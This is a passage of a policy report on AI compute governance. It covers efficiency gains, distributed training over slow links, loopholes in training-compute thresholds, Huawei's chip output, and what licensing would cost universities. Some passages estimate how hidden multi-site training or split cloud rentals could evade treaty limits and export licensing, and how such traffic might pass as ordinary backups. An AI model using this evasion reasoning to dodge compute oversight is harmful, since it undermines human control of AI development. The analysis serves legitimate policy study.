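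The calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods, which may be wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In small experiments, they removed innovations from a modern training method and measured how much efficiency it lost. These innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and others described in the literature accounted for less than a further 10-fold gain.

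Much of the remaining gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. Ho reports a comparison in which a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the extrapolated gain from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

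If that is right, efficiency gains favour the companies with the most chips, and a small secret project would progress more slowly than the headline rate. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and 16 H100s can perform ten thousand times that in 18 days, so the experiments don't show that a cluster of that size would miss the gains. Ho also thinks better data may explain much of the progress, and a small developer can copy data.

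### Training on scattered chips

A developer who can't gather enough chips in one place might use several smaller sites. This is difficult with ordinary training because the sites have to communicate constantly. If each site holds a full copy of a model with 72 billion weights, it has to share its proposed adjustments after every step, about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If a step takes ten seconds, that requires about 115 gigabits per second, far more than a normal internet connection can carry.

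Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *DiLoCo* (2023) that sites can communicate much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps and then sends the total change in its weights. The system averages these changes to update the shared model, and each site continues from there. With eight groups of chips and models of up to 400 million weights, the method matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, sharing every 500 steps would reduce the traffic to about 0.23 gigabits per second, which a business fibre line can handle. Later methods reduce the traffic further by compressing the changes.

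The largest well-documented model pretrained over the internet in this way is probably Covenant-72B, which the Templar project released in March 2026, though someone may have trained a larger one since. It has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total was:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

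Leading developers rarely publish the equivalent figure for their own models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months, roughly 650 times as many as training Covenant-72B took.

Scattered training is therefore far from producing a frontier model, but it could already exceed a low compute limit. Five hidden sites with 16 H100s each could together reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about a year, if splitting the work did not reduce efficiency. The treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so the run would be illegal, but it would be difficult to discover. The same plan would need about 5,000 sites for a run of 10^27 FLOP, and somebody would probably notice purchases on that scale.

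Training over slow connections also matters for the November rule on remote access. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten foreign data centres, all below the licensing limit of about 760. If slow connections between the sites were good enough, the company could do 10^25 FLOP of training in about six weeks. BIS might count the sites as linked, but only if it learned about the arrangement. Ansari points out that programs for recognising AI training become less accurate when a customer splits the work between cloud companies.

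Barnett, who works at MIRI, suggests that governments could limit the memory in each unmonitored cluster, since every site in the simplest version must hold the whole model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the treaty's limit of 1,280 gigabytes would allow about 80 billion weights. Developers could avoid this limit by dividing the model between sites, but the sites would then have to communicate more. Barnett also suggests that governments could lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet companies to look for suspicious traffic, but a transfer of 144 gigabytes every hour or so might look like an ordinary backup.

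### What a limit on training leaves out

A threshold on training compute made most sense when pretraining used nearly all the compute and largely fixed what a model could do. Developers now improve their models substantially after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method to teach "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models can often do better on a hard question by running for longer.

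Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways to gain capability without crossing a threshold.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | A detectable general gain at about 15% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% |
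| Model reuse | Uses an older model to train a new one | Up to about 10 times less compute | Lower the threshold 10 times, or cover any model whose "teacher" is above it |
| Model expansion | Adds new weights to a trained model | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the threshold by a similar amount |
| Longer inference | Spends more compute on each answer | About 100 times less training, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

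Reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning. The European threshold probably covers it, because the AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and an explanatory recital includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in that total. President Biden didn't specify in his executive order whether fine-tuning counted.

Pistillo and Villalobos chose a 15% threshold to separate ordinary adjustments from disguised retraining. They calculated that about 14.4% more compute improves a model just enough to stand out from random variation. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines are more lenient, giving a company that modifies somebody else's model a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Neither threshold affects most hobbyists and small companies, since fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original compute.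 But that estimate dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and Ho says developers have published too little about their later training to show how fast it is growing.

Distillation, the main form of model reuse, trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it secret and release only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy covers that case, but only if the authority knows the teacher exists. The remedy is harder to apply when the student learns from another company's model through a public service. In either case somebody had to train the teacher first, so distillation is more useful for following the most advanced models than for surpassing them.

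Longer inference is the hardest to fit into a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 1,000 times more compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. The gains level off after that for most tasks, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. The developer doesn't always decide how long a model runs, so a user could take a model released below the threshold and effectively push it above.

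Models still need chips to produce longer answers. Barnett notes that if dangerous levels of reasoning take a lot of compute, they may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Monitoring large clusters is less useful when a few long answers are enough to do harm, because a small cluster could produce them. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, so one copy would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory of an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s.

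### Chips from China

Efficient training, scattered sites and longer inference change how many chips a developer needs for training, or where those chips must be. China's own production adds chips that American licences don't cover. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how far that production has come. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the site's cooling capacity, and from that how much power the chips could use. They compared the result with Huawei's chip sales and estimated that about 113,000 of its Ascend chips were operating there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000).

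Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, or between 5% and 6% using the more recent figure of nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger has grown quickly, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 by early 2028.

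A site can be much smaller than Colossus 2 and still be far above any proposed limit. If Huawei's chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks and 10^27 in a year. In practice it would probably take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

Huawei's total output is also small compared with Nvidia's but large in absolute terms. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Nvidia's 2026 output equals about 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's output at roughly 25 times Huawei's. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so China's total is higher than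 Huawei's.

Some of Huawei's output also depends on foreign suppliers. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling ten times as much usable memory as China produces that year would raise that share to only about 11%. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment may therefore now matter more than controls on finished chips.

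In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) reported in September that supply was so tight that Huawei had shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide. For now, a country refused an American licence can't count on buying from Huawei instead.

Chinese developers have made their most visible progress with these chips in running models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. A Chinese news report, Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), adds that the system already handles large-scale user traffic.

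The evidence on training is less clear. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to further train a finished DeepSeek model, a much smaller job than pretraining. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and internet company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, whose training documents disclosed the use of Ascend chips. DeepSeek's technical reports don't confirm the frequent news reports that it also trains on Ascend chips. A detailed account of a large pretraining run, including how often the chips failed and what share of their rated speed they achieved,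 would show how far China could manage without Nvidia.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so governments shouldn't write a fixed number into law. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. A threshold also ignores improvements made after training, including compute used when the model runs, which she said could "dramatically increase the risk profile of a model". She recommended thresholds that adjust as the industry changes, combined with other measures of risk.

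Events have largely supported her. Two months after her paper, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. A regulator who tracked only training FLOP would have missed much of that progress.

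However, Hooker's criticism is about thresholds, and defenders of hardware control have three replies. They argue that new capabilities still tend to appear first at the companies with the most compute. These companies know as much as anyone about efficient training, yet they keep buying more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This suggests that efficiency hasn't made chips less valuable, though it doesn't prove that each new model needs a larger training run, because much of the money goes on serving customers and running experiments.

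The lead may not last long, though. The estimates that put China six to nine months behind suggest that a developer with much less compute can catch up quickly, whether through its own research, distillation or smuggled chips. Chip controls might therefore give governments months to prepare for a new capability, but not keep a determined rival from getting it for years.

Defenders also point out that a company with a million chips can use an efficiency gain too. If a new method cuts the computing power needed for training to a tenth, the company can train a more capable model, run ten times as many experiments, or both. Companies with more chips therefore stay ahead, but this doesn't reduce dangers that depend on what a single model can do. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if another company had a better one.

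The remaining reply is that having more chips lets someone run more copies of a model. If one copy needs 16 H100s, a thief with 16 chips could run one copy, while a company with 160,000 could run 10,000 and use them all at once for research or cyberattacks. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a similar point about national competition. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in capability that year, but that the United States would keep an advantage because it owned far more chips for running models. This reply is convincing for harms that grow with the amount of computing, such as mass hacking, but not for harms that require only one good answer from a model.

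### What would defeat control of hardware

Better algorithms, distillation and longer inference all allow capable models to stay below a fixed compute threshold. Governments can partly fix this by changing the threshold, which the European Commission already has the power to do. A licensing authority could test models in addition to counting FLOP. But each time governments lower the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains, they have to oversee more developers and smaller clusters.

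Hardware control can last longer because some of its methods don't depend on the threshold. Officials could still track new chips from the factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of chips at known sites to keep working too, but to cost more as the number of possible violators grows. The search for hidden sites fails first. Distributed training makes that failure more serious because several hidden sites can do the work of one large one, but it doesn't help someone who can't get chips.

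Releasing a dangerous model would be much worse, because anyone with the weights could run it on a small cluster. Governments would then have to control inference everywhere instead of training in a few large data centres. Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Even an unreleased model would be a problem between rival states, since neither could verify that the other had deleted it.

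Control would also fail if ordinary computers became able to train such a model. One RTX 4090 gaming card could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. At Ho's best guess, a little over four years from now that would be enough to train a model with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. His 80% interval runs from two and a half to fifteen years. The card's small memory would be a further obstacle, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that progress may be slower at small scales. Barnett and the treaty's drafters would try to delay the point at which ordinary computers suffice by restricting research on AI algorithms. Such research is harder to police than chips, and restricting it would stop much harmless work.

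Chinese production is a different kind of threat, because it leaves chips controllable but changes who can control them. The United States can't refuse a licence for an Ascend chip made and used in China, but the Chinese government could. It could also register the chips or let inspectors into Horinger. As Chinese output grows, American export licences will cover less of the world's computing power, and a worldwide limit will depend more on China's agreement.

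## What would licensing cost universities and small research groups?

A typical academic AI project uses about four GPUs, far too few to need a licence under most proposals. But universities usually keep their best chips in shared clusters, and a cluster licence depends on the cluster's total size, however little of it one student uses. The cost to academics would depend on the size at which a government required a licence and on who had to do the paperwork.

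### What academics have

In the early 2010s, university laboratories produced about 65% of the notable AI models that used the most compute for their time. By the early 2020s, their share had fallen to about 10%. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) based these figures on an analysis of 650 models. It also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that teams that included industry researchers had hardware five times as powerful as other teams had.

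Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use. They typically had four GPUs for a few days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chips, and 85% had no budget for renting from cloud companies. Access varied widely, from a professor at an American liberal arts college with four gaming cards in a desktop computer to a Swiss researcher who expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and word of mouth.

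Larger studies have since found much the same. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 lead authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. That may be an underestimate, because 46% of the authors whose answers could be compared with their papers said they had used more GPUs than their papers reported.

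*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures, drawn from 13,921 papers at three conferences on language research. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number, only 11.7% used nine or more GPUs. The median hardware that year could perform 1,248 trillion operations per second, about as many as 1.3 H100s, up from 91 trillion in 2020. These figures include papers by companies, which tend to have more hardware, so the typical university project probably uses less.

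Researchers can do influential work with few chips. Chen and colleagues found that the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had at least 84% of the total computing power but at most 32% of the citations. But citations can't show which experiments researchers never ran. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. Many researchers credited its success to its training objective, and it took about three years for controlled experiments to show that they had overstated the objective's role. Khandelwal and colleagues think such corrections would come sooner if more academics could afford to train models from scratch.

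### Three university machines

The table applies the proposed thresholds to a laboratory with two eight-chip servers, a university cluster and a national research facility. All three are hypothetical, and the speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| | Laboratory | University cluster | National facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 16 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Speed | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
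| Total TPP | 253,000 | 4.7 million | 79 million |
| Above 16 H100s (the treaty)? | No, but exactly on the line | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^17 FLOP/s (*A Narrow Path*)? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^18 FLOP/s (*Keep the Future Human*)? | No | No | Yes |
| Above 12,000,000 TPP (the November rule)? | No | No | Yes, but only some customers count |

Whether the laboratory is covered can depend on a rule's exact wording. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues defines a covered cluster as one "greater than 16 H100-equivalents", which leaves the laboratory out. But a later article describes the chips that may stay unmonitored as having a capacity of "less than 16", which does not exempt a cluster of exactly 16. The drafters probably meant to leave out two servers, since their example of a covered cluster is three servers in one building.

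That example could itself be a problem for universities, because chips in the same place count together. If one research group bought another server, it and a neighbouring group might both have to declare their machines, even if they never worked together.

The treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would also apply to slower equipment. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s, an older data-centre chip, exceed it, although together they are only about as fast as five H100s. Fifty-four RTX 3090 gaming cards, roughly what a large teaching laboratory might have, also exceed it. Whether the gaming cards would count depends on a definition of "AI chip" that the drafters left for later.

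The national facility exceeds every threshold in the table and runs at about half the speed that *A Narrow Path* would ban. The Swiss universities' 10,000 H100s would come within about 1% of that speed.

The November rule, the only one of the four that is law, would affect few universities. It doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. A 5,000-chip facility abroad would cross the threshold only if it supplied about 15% of its capacity to customers headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country.

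### When small projects need a licence

Defenders of licensing can reply that nearly all academic work is far below the higher thresholds. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), says few researchers will need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, but many will need four to eight. A licence that started at 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would not apply to any machine these researchers were likely to own.

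The reply is weaker for shared machines. Suppose 75 students each use four chips on the 300-chip cluster. Each student uses far less than 10^17 FLOP/s, but the cluster as a whole exceeds that threshold, so the university would need a licence under *A Narrow Path* before any of them could use it. The surveys cover what a single project uses, so they give little indication of how many researchers depend on a machine above the threshold.

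A limit on training runs avoids this problem if it is high enough. A university using the whole 300-chip cluster at 40% of its rated speed would take more than two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP, where both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would start requiring a licence. The national facility could do so in about two months, but only if it turned away all its other users.

The treaty's limit of 10^22 FLOP is low enough to affect ordinary academic work. Pythia-6.9B, an open model that researchers often study, has 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Training it therefore took roughly:

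6 × 6.9 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a university could repeat that training in 32 days on a single server with eight H100s. The server would be half the size of the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored, but the run would still need approval from the treaty's inspectors. Most fine-tuning would stay below the limit. For example, training a model with 70 billion weights on another billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 4% of the limit.

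But researchers often train many small versions of a model to find the best settings, and the treaty's definition of a training run includes such "large-scale hyperparameter searches". A hundred runs of 10^20 FLOP each could therefore count as one run of 10^22 FLOP.

The higher thresholds might not stay high either. If an authority lowered the 10^17 threshold to 10^16 to keep up with better algorithms, anyone with more than about 10 H100s would need a licence, including the two-server laboratory. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, that cut would be due after one year.

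The treaty would restrict some academics however few chips they used, because it would limit research into better training methods. An exemption for small clusters would not help a researcher whose subject was forbidden. Hao and colleagues classed 47% of the papers they studied as mainly about algorithms, a category that includes new model designs and ways of training. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be narrow, so the treaty might still allow many of these papers.

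### What happened when the United States regulated pathogens

No government is known to license university AI clusters, so nobody has measured what that costs. The closest precedent with measured costs is the US system for controlling dangerous pathogens and toxins.

*Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015) traces the US system for registering pathogen laboratories to 1995, when a man with ties to a white supremacist group used a forged letterhead to order plague bacteria by post. Laboratories that sent or received listed pathogens then had to register. After someone posted anthrax spores to several Americans in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that had the bacteria. The list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had kept old samples without sending or receiving any had never needed to register. A registry of newly sold AI chips would likewise miss the chips that people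 already owned.

Congress tightened the rules on pathogens in 2001 and 2002. Laboratories had to register the pathogens they held as well as those they transferred, and submit to inspections. Everyone who needed access to the pathogens had to give the government identifying information, such as fingerprints, for a security check. By the end of 2012, the system covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

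Dias, Casman and colleagues measured the effect on research in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules didn't cover, as a control. Morse gives their figures for papers published per million dollars of US research funding.

| Subject | Before the rules | After the rules | Cost per paper rose by a factor of |
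|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. If the same trend affected all three subjects, costs rose by a further factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

Morse argues that the rules alone can't explain the fall. The government greatly increased spending on defence against biological weapons after 2001, and money for new laboratories and inexperienced teams may produce few papers at first. *Klebsiella* research didn't have the same funding boom, so a comparison with it can't separate the effects of the rules from those of sudden growth.

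Some of what critics feared didn't happen. The total number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeping institutions. American scientists published more with foreign colleagues on Ebola and less on anthrax, though the anthrax decline was limited to work that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. But researchers left the regulated subjects at a higher rate than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*.

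The analogy with computing is limited. Anthrax research needs secure laboratories to protect people from infection, whereas servers pose no such risk. Students can also use a licensed cluster remotely, which isn't possible with live anthrax. Both differences suggest that compute licences would cost less per researcher. But AI chips have far more uses than anthrax bacteria, so a low threshold could affect many more departments.

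### Known costs and predicted ones

The table separates costs already observed in research funding, export control or pathogen research from what those costs might mean for a university with licensed chips.

| Cost | What is documented | What might happen under a compute licence |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Universities with fewer support staff leave more grant paperwork to researchers | Small colleges might avoid buying chips that need a licence |
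| Delay | US export reviews can take 90 days | A student could lose most of the time available for a project |
| Security | Pathogen laboratories must have each user checked | Universities might have to vet every student on a shared cluster |
| Inspection | Officials may inspect pathogen laboratories | Inspectors might ask to see private training data |
| Foreign researchers | Pathogen law excludes citizens of certain countries | Some students and partners might lose access to clusters |
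| Dependence on cloud companies | Renting a server for five years can cost over three times as much as buying it | Laboratories might rent from a licensed company to avoid needing their own licence |

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) describes the first of these problems in American research funding. A $293 million programme for AI in science opened in March 2026, with its first deadline about six weeks later. A university with proposal staff and existing partners could respond much more easily than one where a professor had to do everything between classes. The paper's account of the burden is mostly qualitative, but a complicated licence application would probably favour the same universities.

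Hao and colleagues found that the median project lasted 123 days. A 90-day review would take up nearly three-quarters of that time if the researchers couldn't begin without a licence. The same delay would matter little to a university that needed only one licence for a cluster it used for five years.

Vetting could be especially awkward for teaching. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counted 87 academic clusters, nine of which were accessible by simple request. Several universities let students use part of a larger research machine. If everyone on a licensed cluster needed a security check, a lecturer might have to start the checks months before a course began, or teach it on separate hardware.

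Foreign students could lose access altogether. The pathogen law bars citizens of countries that the US government says repeatedly support terrorism, except those who are permanent US residents. The AI Diffusion Rule could also have affected foreign students, because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted "permanent regular employees" of American and allied organisations from this part of its control on model weights. A doctoral student on a temporary contract might not have qualified. Few universities would have been affected, because the control covered only the unpublished weights of the most advanced models.

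Medical researchers would face a different problem under the treaty, because inspectors could examine the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. The draft limits copying and disclosure, and mentions health records among the information to be protected. But a hospital would still have to let foreign inspectors see the data unless it received a medical exception.

Khandelwal and colleagues also show why many academics prefer to own their hardware. In 2024 a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The real difference is smaller, because a university that owns a server also pays for electricity and staff. A laboratory that had to move its chips to a monitored data centre under the treaty would still own them, so it might pay for space and power but not full rental prices.

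### How export rules have treated small buyers

The AI Diffusion Rule is the most detailed example of an exemption for small buyers, although the government never enforced it. The rule would have let one buyer outside China and the other embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The laboratory in the earlier table would have used less than 1% of this allowance and the university cluster about 18%. The national facility would have needed three years' allowance, or a licence if it was in a country outside the allied group.

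Even with the exemption, the buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to prohibited users, and the seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, so shipping the university cluster all at once would have required advance notice.

The allowance of 1,700 H100s a year belonged to the organisation that ultimately owned the chips, so departments of one university would have had to share it. If a ministry legally owned the equipment of every public university in a country, all those universities might have had to share one allowance.

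Smaller countries could also have run into the national limit. Switzerland wasn't in the allied group, so it could have received at most 790 million TPP by the end of 2027. Another 10,000 H100s for its universities would have used about a fifth of that. Only the Swiss government, not its universities, could have doubled the limit by giving the United States security assurances.

On the day the rule appeared, the European Commission said it was concerned about the restrictions on some EU members. Poland, one of the countries outside the allied group, also objected. How universities reacted is much less well documented, and because the rule was not enforced, nobody could measure how it would have affected research.

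The draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have given lighter treatment to orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300 chips. The laboratory and the university cluster would both have qualified. The national facility, equivalent to about 2,000 GB300s, would have faced the stricter process for larger orders.

Fudan University expected small buyers to face demanding conditions too, including checks on their funding and proof that they had existed before October 2022. That proof would be easy for an established university to provide but impossible for a research institute founded later. Fudan also thought that BIS might require the chips to report their location. It based these predictions on existing export rules and press reports because BIS never published the draft.

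### Exemptions and simpler licences

A size-based exemption would help most if the threshold applied to each project as well as to the cluster. A university could then register a 300-chip machine once and let each project use up to, say, 16 chips without further permission. The cluster's scheduling software already records who uses which chips and for how long. Officials would need to check that several users weren't secretly working on the same large model, but they could concentrate on the few who used a large share of the machine.

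A fixed exemption would cover fewer projects as academics bought faster hardware. The median speed in Chen and colleagues' sample grew by about 69% a year between 2020 and 2025. If that growth continued, the typical project would reach the speed of 16 H100s in about 2030. The authority would then have to raise the exemption or start licensing ordinary research. Raising it could be hard to justify, since algorithms would be improving too.

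One licence per institution would reduce the number of applications. Pathogen regulation works partly this way. The facility registers, then applies for access for individual scientists. A university could similarly hold the licence for its cluster, keep the records and answer to inspectors, while its researchers follow internal rules. But if one group violated the licence, everyone could lose access to the cluster.

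Small colleges may not have anyone to manage such a licence, but they could use a larger university's cluster. In south-west Germany, several universities and colleges already share machines through a network called bwHPC. The lead institution could hold the licence for all of them.

Fast review would most help the few academic projects that needed their own approval. ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on American research computers, is a possible model. It quickly approves small requests suited to a first project and sends large ones to competitive review. A licensing authority could do the same and automatically approve an application if officials missed a deadline.

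Researchers would also need room to change their plans, since experiments often go wrong in the first week. The treaty would let its technical body approve a set of small changes before a training run began, and the developer would report only the ones it made. These would include a different learning rate, for example, but probably not a new idea a student had halfway through the run.

### Public computing power

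Governments could also pay for machines that academics share. The operators' professional staff could handle the licence and the security requirements, and researchers would apply for computing time instead of permission to own chips. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving priority to work that companies are likely to neglect, such as testing the safety of large models.

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. It gives researchers access to computers, data and models from government agencies and more than 25 private partners, including large technology companies. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer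 Center.

The centre will receive $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026). That money is for running and coordinating the programme. It can't pay for research or new infrastructure, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the funding call. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 5,000 H100s would cost more than $150 million, before buildings, networking and electricity. NAIRR therefore still depends on other agencies and companies for its computers.

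Public machines don't automatically reach the people with the least computing power. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Some concentration is to be expected, since those universities also do much of the research. But smaller institutions may need help with applications and software as well as an allocation of chips.

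*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex work, while the rest rely on limited free services. Exempting owners of small clusters from licensing would do little for researchers who own no suitable chips. A public computing facility abroad could help them if its licence let people from other countries log in.

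Public funding can also end while the licensing requirement remains. NSF's current award for ACCESS runs out in 2027, and the new centre is still working out how a permanent NAIRR will operate. A university that gave up its own cluster expecting to use a public one would then have to compete for time elsewhere, or buy chips again and apply for a licence.

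## Would licensing concentrate power or infringe rights?

Even a quick and cheap licence would give whoever ran the scheme a say over who may build advanced AI. The largest companies already have some of that power because they own most of the chips, and a badly designed licence would give them more. A government that could switch off chips in other countries would have even more. American free-speech law probably wouldn't stop the government from controlling chips, because it protects published code much better than machinery.

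### Companies that can afford the rules

In his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early case against proposals to license developers of the most capable models. He compared a trained model to a pen or a computer, a general-purpose tool whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI, and he thought a rule meant to guarantee safety during development would end up limiting who could have a full model.

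Licensed companies and their governments would hold the most powerful models, and everyone else would get only the access those companies chose to sell. Howard expected this imbalance to attract the people who most wanted power. He thought society could defend itself better if many people could study and use the technology.

Supporters of licensing reply that wide access also helps attackers, and that nobody can recall a model after its release. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on the threat. A software company can often fix a security flaw within days of learning about it, but no government can develop a vaccine and give it to a whole population that quickly.

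Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) explains that this can happen without corruption, because officials rely on companies for technical knowledge and find it hard not to defer to them. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute in Virginia, says technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. Besides AI companies, he worries about doctors, lawyers, schools and media companies whose work AI could replace. A single AI regulator would give them all one place to lobby, where they could seek, for example, a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI's work.

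That argument is stronger against a general AI regulator than against an office that only records who owns 10,000 chips, because such an office could do little to help a lawyers' association. The argument would become relevant to chip licensing if the licence also set conditions on how models trained on those chips could be used.

Chip companies have mostly lobbied for weaker controls, as Nvidia did when it opposed tracking. Even so, the rules have favoured large American companies, most recently through the November rule, which exempts buyers with American headquarters.

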